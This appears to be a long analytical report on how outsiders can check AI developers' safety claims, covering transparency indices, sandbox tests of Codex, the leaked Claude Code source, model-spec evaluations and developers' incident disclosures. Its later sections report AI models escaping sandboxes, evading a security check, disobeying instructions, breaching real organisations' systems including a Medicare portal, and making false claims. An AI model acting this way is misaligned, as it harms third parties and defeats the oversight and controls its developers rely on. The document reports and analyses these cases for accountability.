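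### One entry, from source text to count

The published entry for Claude Code shows how a developer's document can affect a survey's statistics. The third-party testing field is for listing which outside organisations tested the agent and what their tests covered. The annotator filled it with a reference to a section of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Claude Code can run on. That section covers Gray Swan's benchmark for attacks on agents, which Anthropic also used for its later figures on Opus 4.7. With this reference entered, Claude Code became the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

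But Staufer and colleagues also report that third-party testing is documented for only three agents, not including Claude Code, and that they found no information on such testing for 23 others. Claude Code must be one of the four agents in neither group. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is the rule that tests of a model alone don't count as tests of an agent unless they have the right context. An annotator could apply that rule either way to a model tested with tools.

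The count of system cards has a similar problem. Claude Code is among the four agents listed as having their own card, but its entry cites only a section on agentic misuse in the Opus 4.5 card. According to a case study elsewhere in the paper, only two systems have an agent-specific card. The main finding holds either way, since at least 26 of the 30 agents have no such card. But a comparison between two companies could easily depend on one of these borderline decisions, so anyone comparing companies should read the entries as well as the totals.

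A filled field can also hide differences that matter to a customer. According to Claude Code's entry on sandboxing, users turn the sandbox on with a command. A count of agents with a documented sandbox does not distinguish Claude Code from an agent whose sandbox is always on.

### Scores for whole companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that agents run on. Its 100 indicators cover how a company built its main model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a sufficient disclosure. A company's score is in effect the number of indicators it satisfies. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for the six that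 didn't submit one, including Anthropic. Companies then had a chance to clarify their practices.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't rule out that a model had already seen some of the answers.

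The fall in the average is uncertain evidence of growing secrecy because the 2025 edition had new indicators, some of them stricter, and covered a different set of companies. The earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, also followed a change of method, which let companies submit previously unpublished information for the first time. Changes in what individual companies disclose are better evidence, since stricter scoring can't explain them. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

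The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collects public material and sends companies a survey. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counts. The published grades are averages, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

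The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, but the drop means little by itself because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

### The indicator on external testing before release

One indicator in the AI Safety Index is whether outsiders tested a company's model before release. The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet for the previous edition, from December 2025, presents the findings alongside the European Union's code of practice, which calls for qualified, independent evaluators with enough access, information and time.

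For GPT-5, the sheet lists nine outside groups as testers. The longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks, and the external tests finished after OpenAI's own staff were using the model widely. OpenAI had the final say on what its system card included from the testers' reports, although METR published its full report separately. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sheet lists Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Both tested early versions for signs of misaligned behaviour. Google DeepMind used outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't name them, and its own staff rated how serious the findings were. The entry for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned".

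xAI told the institute that it had commissioned external tests of Grok 4, gave testers more than five weeks and finished before the model was in wide use inside the company. On paper, that compares well with OpenAI's two to three weeks. But xAI didn't name the testers, so nobody can ask them whether it is true. OpenAI's less flattering account is worth more as evidence, because METR and the other named groups could contradict it.

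Readers can't trace how much such a difference counted, because the experts consider external testing with other evidence and publish only one grade for the whole area. In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of external testers, but its published grade there was a C+, the same as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grade doesn't take into account OpenAI's containment failure in July.

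### Disclosure and conduct

Scoring disclosure means checking whether a company has published something, while scoring conduct means judging what the company did. A company that admits outsiders tested its agent for a single afternoon deserves a good mark for disclosure and a poor one for conduct, and the marks should be reversed for a company that arranges months of careful testing but publishes nothing.

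The AI Agent Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index deal almost entirely with disclosure. The AI Safety Index also grades conduct, but its experts learn about much of that conduct from the companies' own documents and survey answers. Their grades are better supported when the conduct is public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. Anyone with the old and new versions of a policy can confirm such a change. Readers can also see from the text whether a safety framework lacks a measurable threshold or doesn't identify who can stop a release.

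Documents can't show whether a company follows a practice it has described. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, publishes the labels that its web crawlers use to identify themselves to websites. But Staufer and colleagues report that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, documented Perplexity crawlers that didn't identify themselves. Finding this discrepancy required traffic records, because the published labels would have been the same either way.

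Some disclosures are easier to check. ChatGPT Agent digitally signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can use OpenAI's published key to confirm where the request came from. No other agent in the index does this. However, a website can't use the signatures to confirm that OpenAI's agents never send unsigned requests.

If a survey finds no published account of a safeguard, that is only weak evidence that the developer lacks it, just as when a single system card omits it. Only one of the five Chinese agents in the index has a published safety framework, and the researchers warn that the others may have safety practices that are not publicly documented. An omission is evidence of what a company does only if there is good reason to think the company would have published the safeguard if it had one.

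### Whether scoring rewards paperwork

One objection to these surveys is that they reward companies for writing documents, which a large company can do without making anything safer. The surveys contain evidence for this. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that the scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in.

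IBM scored 95 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way for users to stop its watsonx agent, which acts autonomously. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did best in the transparency index, but business platforms had the most gaps in the AI Agent Index, with 66% of their safety fields empty against 44% for chat agents. The two surveys cover different companies and questions, so these results don't contradict each other, but IBM's high score doesn't mean that it documents its agents thoroughly.

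The researchers can partly answer this objection. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the team made several indicators stricter so that disclosures would be useful. In 2024, the index also led companies to publish previously private information on an average of 16.6 indicators, including the computing power used in training. Staufer and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They describe the combination of lofty safety frameworks and missing test results as a weaker form of "safety-washing", and they acknowledge that companies could quote their own index selectively, so they publish every entry in full for others to check. The AI Safety Index relies on its experts to recognise documents that lack substance, and its summer edition concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

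These answers don't make a high score evidence of safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Still, some disclosures are more than paperwork. A company that names a tester or gives a figure for computing power would have to explain itself if the claim turned out to be false. It takes much less risk by referring to a general safety framework. HubSpot, for example, names the firm that tested its Breeze agents for security weaknesses, but publishes neither the method nor the results. If a survey gave more credit for such details, companies would find it harder to score well with paperwork alone.

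### Why dated copies matter

Companies can edit a web page without announcing it. If a researcher reads a page in December and the text is different in June, there are at least three possible explanations: the researcher made a mistake, the company changed its practice, or the company only reworded the page. A dated copy of the December page shows whether the researcher made a mistake. Staufer and colleagues archived every web source they linked to, so a company can't refute an entry by pointing to the current page.

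Dating the entries also keeps correct ones from misleading readers. Claude Code's entry describes the approval prompts as they were in December 2025, before Anthropic changed the default mode. The engineering posts of May 2026 came too late for the index, so its blanks don't account for anything those posts disclosed.

The surveys also change between versions. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release of 20 February 2026, reported 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents or concerns. The current version of the AI Agent Index has 227 empty fields, and the revised paper lists eight agents with incidents or concerns. Both versions describe the same 30 agents as of the same date, so later changes to the products can't explain the differences. The researchers may have applied stricter rules or corrected mistakes.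 Anyone who cites "the 2025 AI Agent Index" for one of these numbers needs to give the version, or a reader who looks it up may think the number is wrong.

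## What outsiders can test on released agent software

The AI Agent Index relied on documentation even for agents whose source code was public. But outsiders can read that code, and because a released agent runs on its user's own computer, they can also watch what it does.

### What anyone can examine

OpenAI has made more of its coding agent public than Anthropic has. The command-line version of Codex is open source, so anyone may read, change and redistribute the code, which came to about 1.1 million lines in July 2026, according to *Harness Engineering*. In Codex, an AI reviewer can approve actions in place of the user. OpenAI publishes the default policy that this reviewer is supposed to apply, although a business customer may replace part of it.

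Anthropic publishes the code of Claude Code's sandbox but not the rest of the agent. An outsider can read this code to learn how the sandbox enforces a rule, but would need other evidence to learn when Claude Code uses the sandbox or which rules it passes to it. Willison notes that Claude Code's sandbox relies on Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. Codex also uses both, so a tester who understands them can apply that knowledge to either agent.

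Companies can also withdraw this kind of access. Google developed its Gemini command-line agent in the open. In June 2026 it ended the service for consumers in favour of a successor whose source code it doesn't publish, so outsiders can test only how the successor behaves.

Documentation helps a tester decide which tests to run. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes an instruction in a project file, which is only a preference, from a permission rule, which is a control, and a sandbox, which is a boundary in the operating system. Users can remove all of these, but not a managed policy, which an administrator sets. Testing an instruction takes many runs, because a model might follow it nine times and ignore it the tenth. A sandbox should block the same command every time, so a few runs provide much stronger evidence. Claude Code can also export a log of permission decisions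 and other events, with an identifier that links each event to the prompt that led to it.

Some developers publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends disclosing them in system cards or on a website. A published prompt can show that an odd behaviour was intended, but it doesn't prove that the company's servers use the same text. In Chan's example, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its system prompt. Reading the authorised prompt would not have warned anyone of this. Users who run an agent on their own machine can inspect the instructions that the local harness sends, but not those that the server adds, such as Codex's system message.

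### Checking that the network is off by default

A tester can check in an afternoon whether Codex's network access is really off by default, as OpenAI's manual says.

The tester first decides exactly what to test, for example Codex 0.144.1, the July 2026 version that *Harness Engineering* examined, on one Linux laptop. A fresh user account prevents old settings from affecting the result. OpenAI publishes ready-to-run programs on the Codex releases page, so the tester can install that exact version and keep the file.

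The tester should next check the default policy. According to the manual, the network stays off unless the user changes a setting called `network_access`. The manual is undated and describes the current product, so the tester should also find the setting's default value in the source code for version 0.144.1. Employers can impose their own settings, so the tester should make sure the laptop has no employer settings.

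The connection test needs only an ordinary program that fetches a web page. OpenAI's `codex sandbox` command runs such a program in the sandbox without involving the model.

| Run | Result if the claim is true | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a web page outside the sandbox | The page loads | The laptop or the website is offline, so the other runs prove nothing |
| Fetch the same page through `codex sandbox` | The request fails | The sandbox allows the network by default, or the tester missed a setting |
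| Ask Codex to fetch the page with a command, and refuse any approval prompt | The page doesn't load | Ordinary sessions have looser limits than the test command |
| Turn on `network_access` and ask again | The page loads | Something other than this setting blocked the earlier requests |

The test includes runs outside the sandbox and with the setting turned on because a request can fail for many reasons. Without these runs, a tester could mistake a broken Wi-Fi connection for evidence that the sandbox works.

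Finally, the tester records the version, operating system, settings, exact commands, output and date. If Codex behaves as OpenAI says, the finding is that on this laptop, with default settings, Codex 0.144.1 blocked a web request that succeeded once the network setting was turned on. This is narrower than "Codex has no network access", but somebody else can repeat the test.

The result may not hold for other versions or other computers. OpenAI changed the mechanism behind the Linux sandbox in version 0.115, so a test of 0.114 would be poor evidence about 0.144.1. The macOS and native Windows versions use different mechanisms and need their own tests. Testers can also lose track of which version they have, because some copies of an agent update themselves and others don't. Anthropic's set-up page for Claude Code lists package managers whose copies change only when the user upgrades them.

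The claim also covers only the commands that Codex runs. The harness itself has to contact OpenAI's servers to use the model. Web search is on by default too, so text from OpenAI's stored copies of web pages can reach the agent even when its commands are offline.

One blocked web request doesn't show that the sandbox blocks every kind of connection. Readers can check the code to see whether the rule covers all network traffic or only some types. Neither the code nor the test reveals the settings on OpenAI's servers, in the cloud version of Codex, or on its staff's machines.

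### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Most users download Codex as a finished program, which a person can't easily read, rather than building it from its source code. The newer standalone installers fetch the program from OpenAI's server and use the public code site GitHub only if that fails. Someone who reads the code on GitHub and then installs Codex this way is trusting OpenAI to have made the program from that code.

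A signed release partly closes this gap. The developer attaches a digital signature to the finished file, and the user's computer checks that the file has not changed since. OpenAI signs the Linux version of Codex with Sigstore, which lets developers sign files without creating a long-term secret key. In December 2025, OpenAI checked that its macOS package was signed and notarised, meaning that Apple had scanned it for malicious software. Anthropic signs Claude Code for macOS and Windows and publishes checksums, short codes computed from each file that change if the file does. These measures protect users from a stranger who tampers with the download, but not from a developer who publishes one version of the code and signs a program made from another.

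A reproducible build would deal with that case. The developer sets up the build so that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Outsiders can then build the program themselves and compare its checksum with that of the official download. If the two match, the official program came from the published code. Only a few people need to do this for everyone else to benefit. OpenAI doesn't promise reproducible builds of Codex in its description of its Linux signatures, and outsiders can't make this check for Claude Code because they don't have authorised access to the source.

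Remote attestation covers programs on somebody else's server, which neither of the other methods does. It is a hardware-generated cryptographic proof of which program a computer is running. When the server starts, a secure chip computes a checksum of the software and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The user's computer verifies the signature and compares the checksum with that of the published program. This works best with reproducible builds, since otherwise the user knows which file the server runs but not what the file does.

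Chan suggests that developers could promise to use attestation in the future to prove that the system prompt in use matches the published one, but warns that it might slow their systems down. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer it for its coding agent. Even if they did, the proof would cover only the servers that produced it, so a company could attest its public service honestly and run a different program on its research machines.

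### The accidental release of Claude Code's source

On 30 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code and mistakenly included a source map. Companies that keep their code private usually scramble it before release, and this file allowed anyone to undo the scrambling. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, noticed the file and made the code public on 31 March. *Inside Claude Code*, a news article on the release, reported that the code ran to over 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times.

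Anthropic confirmed the leak. A spokesperson told Fortune that it was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, pointed out that the code was for the harness and did not include the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.

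The leak of Claude Code's source code let readers compare Anthropic's documentation of a closed product with the code itself, and the company had no chance to choose what they saw. *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (Noles, 2026) reports that the documentation emphasises permission prompts, read-only defaults and sandboxing. Engineers who studied the code found more than 40 tools, each with its own permission gate. *Harness Engineering*, which used the same release, describes the sandbox as opt-in, as the AI Agent Index had already concluded from documents alone. The documentation was therefore accurate on permissions and sandboxing. Anyone with the files could also have checked the read-only default.

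The source also contained features that the documentation had left out. Several were switched off, including a voice interface and an agent that would run continuously in the background. Another, an "undercover mode", let the agent contribute to public code projects without leaving a sign of its involvement. A user who tested only the published program would have had little chance of finding the features that were switched off. Source access helps most with such omissions, because tests can confirm what a document describes but are a poor way to discover what it leaves out.

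According to *Inside Claude Code*, the files included a measurement showing that one version of an unreleased model made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Without the test or the definition of a false claim, outsiders can do little with these figures except ask Anthropic about them.

Outsiders could not use the files to check much of what Anthropic says about its agents, including how the model was trained, what happens on the company's servers, and whether users really approve 93% of permission prompts. They also could not determine from the files how the release happened. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied it. Resolving the dispute would require the company's release records.

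The release also becomes weaker evidence over time. By July, Anthropic was distributing version 2.1.206, and *Harness Engineering* warns that it may differ from the March code. Most readers have also seen only copies, and Noles noted that his conclusions depended on the copy being broadly faithful. With Codex, by contrast, a reader can get the current version's code from OpenAI and compare it with the previous version.

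### Tests against published behaviour specifications

Outsiders can learn little from source code about how the model will behave within the limits that the harness sets. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are published behaviour specifications, which describe how the companies' models should act. Outsiders can send a model test questions and compare its answers with its developer's specification.

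In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against three companies' published specifications. They split the specifications into 118 statements and had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each one, keeping 20 per statement, or 2,360 in total. A model then judged whether each answer complied. In the main comparison, each company's model judged its own answers against that company's specification. They reasoned that a developer's models should at least satisfy the developer's rules by their own judgement. By this measure, Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. Averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar results.

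These percentages don't measure how often the models break their rules in everyday use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers. The ranking is also uncertain because each company's models were tested against different rules. For Google, the researchers used rules from 2022 for an earlier system called Sparrow, and Chan says it's unclear whether these still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

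Some of the violations were hardly failures. Under one OpenAI rule, the model should help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice, with a disclaimer. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which is probably what most people would want in an emergency. Ahmed and colleagues blamed the rule's wording, which the judges had applied too literally.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for flaws in the specifications themselves. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values and compared the responses of twelve models. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common. The researchers traced part of the problem to principles that contradict each other or are too vague to separate a good answer from a bad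 one. A model can't satisfy two conflicting rules, so a low score may reflect flaws in the document more than flaws in the model.

OpenAI has since published its own test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

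The gain since GPT-4o is large, though Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that some of it is due to changes in the Model Spec since OpenAI trained the older models. The two-point gap at the top is about a dozen prompts and could easily be chance. GPT-5 Thinking was also grading itself, which may have helped it. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, since the scores are not weighted by importance or by how often each situation arises.

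Outsiders can rerun this test, which makes it better evidence than a percentage in a system card. The instructions for the public code, *model spec evals*, include a sample run in which GPT-4o mini complied on 62.2% of 587 prompts. The run took 40 minutes, and the grader processed about 33 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A small research group could afford such a run and could also use a grader from another company.

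Anthropic also tests its models against its constitution. *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of the method, says that an investigator model receives a briefing on 40 areas of the document and invents situations in which following the constitution would differ from ordinary good behaviour. Anthropic then scores the conversations on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for full agreement. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's percentages because the documents, situations and scales differ.

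There is less public evidence about agents. Guo and Wolfe's prompts cover only text conversations, and OpenAI measures internally how well its agents follow the Model Spec. Chan found a similar gap in the GPT-5.3 Codex system card, which covers sandboxes and destructive actions but includes no clear test of whether the model pauses to ask for clarification or approval when it should. Customers who leave an agent to work alone would probably care more about that than about most of what the text prompts measure.

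An outsider could test how a released agent handles unclear permissions by giving it, say, a hundred tasks whose instructions don't make clear what it may change, and counting how often it stops to ask. Even a good result would need some caution, because models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently during them.

### When users noticed a fault before Anthropic explained it

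Outside evidence comes from ordinary use as well as deliberate tests. Thousands of people use Claude Code every day, and in March 2026 many of them began to complain that it had got worse.

According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI, analysed over 6,800 coding sessions with nearly 235,000 tool calls and concluded that Claude Code had deteriorated since about February. A member of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, thanked her for the analysis and said that a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users affected only the display, not the reasoning itself.

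On 23 April, Anthropic published its explanation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so the model forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
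- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. A wider set of tests later found a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Willison observed that the complaints were about real problems, which were in the harness and not in the models. Someone testing the same models directly through Anthropic's API would not have found them, because the changes did not affect the API.

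Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many employees used a different build from the public one. An internal experiment made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and a separate display change hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

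The bug is also a reason not to expect too much from open code. Anthropic released version 2.1.88, whose source became public, four days after introducing the bug and eleven days before fixing it, so the exposed code very probably contained the fault. But Anthropic's reviewers had already missed it with full access to the code, as had its automated tests. Users found the symptoms because they were running long, interrupted sessions that the tests didn't cover.

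Users were less able to identify the cause. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes. There may have been another problem, the display change may have distorted her records, or the early decline may have been noise. Some of the other evidence of a decline from that time is weak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the security company Veracode, which found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, but the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%.

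Nolan also reports widespread speculation that Anthropic had lowered quality to save scarce computing power. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and that the faults had specific technical causes. Users' logs can show that the agent's behaviour changed, and sometimes when, but an outsider would need the company's internal messages from the time to find out why it made a change.

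## Developers' own reports of safeguards that failed

Users noticed the faults in Claude Code because they worked with it every day. When a safeguard fails during a developer's own training or testing, no customers see it, and the public often learns of it only if the developer reports it. These reports help readers check other claims because they show both what a developer had stated or assumed and what its models did. OpenAI and Anthropic published several of these reports between July and September 2026.

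### What OpenAI's evaluations missed in a long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when a limited number of staff began to use the model, it behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

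The post gives two main examples. In the first, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past the sandbox's limits to do so. In the second, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on.

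Outsiders can confirm part of the first example. The model's submission appeared on a public site, and OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite it. But those pages don't show what instructions the model had or whether it escaped a sandbox, so readers have to rely on OpenAI for those details.

OpenAI's explanation is that many safety controls check one action at a time, while each step of a long task can be acceptable even if the steps together add up to something nobody would have approved. An approval system may therefore work exactly as its developer describes and still miss a plan that the agent spreads over several hours.

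OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been worse at. It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and it gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then resumed limited access.

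This is fairly weak evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it reran or what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught. The tasks also came from known failures, the same sort of material that shaped the new safeguards, so new kinds of misbehaviour would be a harder test. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself, and some readers would rate two of its "low-severity" cases higher. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, had the command not timed out. In the other, the model tried, without a good reason, to get into computing resources that belonged to other employees. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these examples, because readers couldn't question the ratings without them.

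The post also says that OpenAI had not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards since access resumed several weeks earlier. This statement covers only one system in internal use, not training or evaluations. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face during evaluations that month. An OpenAI model had also got into an Australian government system in June, but the company didn't find out until August. Neither incident makes the July statement false, but how reassuring it is depends on how well OpenAI looked for circumvention.

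### Three breaches during Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

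In the evaluations, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

Anthropic was thus admitting that a stated condition of its tests had been false since at least April, when the earliest incidents occurred. Interviews with staff would probably have missed this error, as they would OpenAI's mistake over graders and the chain of thought, but trying to load a web page from inside the test environment would probably have revealed it. Anthropic accepts that careful validation of this kind, or live monitoring of the logs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

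In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and ended the attack. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The caution is right, since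 each model faced a different scenario.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model act as its developers intend. The false prompt supports this reading. The four Opus 4.7 runs count against it, as does Anthropic's view that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of ideal whatever the model believed. Readers can accept the facts in the post without accepting this label, which comes from an interested party. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, which may well be true, but the post reports no test of it.

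Unlike most incident reports, this one gives the total number of runs, so the rate can be calculated as six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had a working connection, so the rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real system if it had the chance. The company also doesn't explain how it searched the transcripts or how many cases the search might have missed. The review covered only cybersecurity evaluations, not training or everyday use by staff.

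On 31 August, Anthropic published a follow-up on what it had changed. The company had temporarily halted training, strengthened its security procedures and made organisational changes, according to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Outsiders can't test these claims. Anthropic had said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts, but the review was still being planned at the end of August.

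### The Medicare case

The June incident in Australia is unusually well documented because the affected government released its own records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November 2026 at a senator's request.

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never intended to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to answer a research question about government spending on medicines from published statistics. The model instead gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has said it found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

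OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 83 days after the breach, counting in either country's time. The dates usually given, 18 June for the breach and 10 September for the notice, are 84 days apart because the first is the date in the United States and the second is the date in Australia. In Australia, the breach happened early on 19 June.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have known about the breach for the first 54 of those days. After the Hugging Face incident, it began reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs, and found the breach there. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, but the company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. Although the size of the search may excuse the first delay, it is a poor excuse for the second, when OpenAI had already documented the incident. The company's chief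 strategy officer, Jason Kwon, more or less conceded this to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia saw it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and initially rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. The government took nine days to pass the news to that office, and OpenAI contributed little to the delay beyond its choice of address.

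The content of OpenAI's account also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September said much the same. On 29 September, OpenAI published a longer statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports as saying that the model had retrieved internal files and credentials from the service. OpenAI may have learned this only after it sent the email, but for at least a week officials were working from a description that understated what the model had done.

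Services Australia's security team went through the agency's own logs to see whether the model had done anything beyond what the email described. This is better than asking OpenAI for more detail, because OpenAI didn't control the system that held the logs. Organisations affected by an agent can therefore be well placed to check a developer's account, if they learn of the incident before their logs expire.

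### How long disclosure took

In another case, the developer knew what had happened and chose not to disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes an early September Reuters investigation that revealed OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

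The table also includes two milder cases that OpenAI published on 16 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives the dates they occurred.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Developer told those affected | Publication | Who found it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | 16 September 2026, by OpenAI | OpenAI |
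| OpenAI agents share files online against instructions | April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 16 September 2026, by OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Weeks before publication, according to Reuters | Unclear | Early September 2026, by Reuters | Unclear |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation proved hard to reach | 30 July 2026, by Anthropic | Anthropic |
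| OpenAI's long-running model escapes its limits | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 20 July 2026, by OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI model breaches the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 (US time) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September 2026, by Australia's prime minister | OpenAI |

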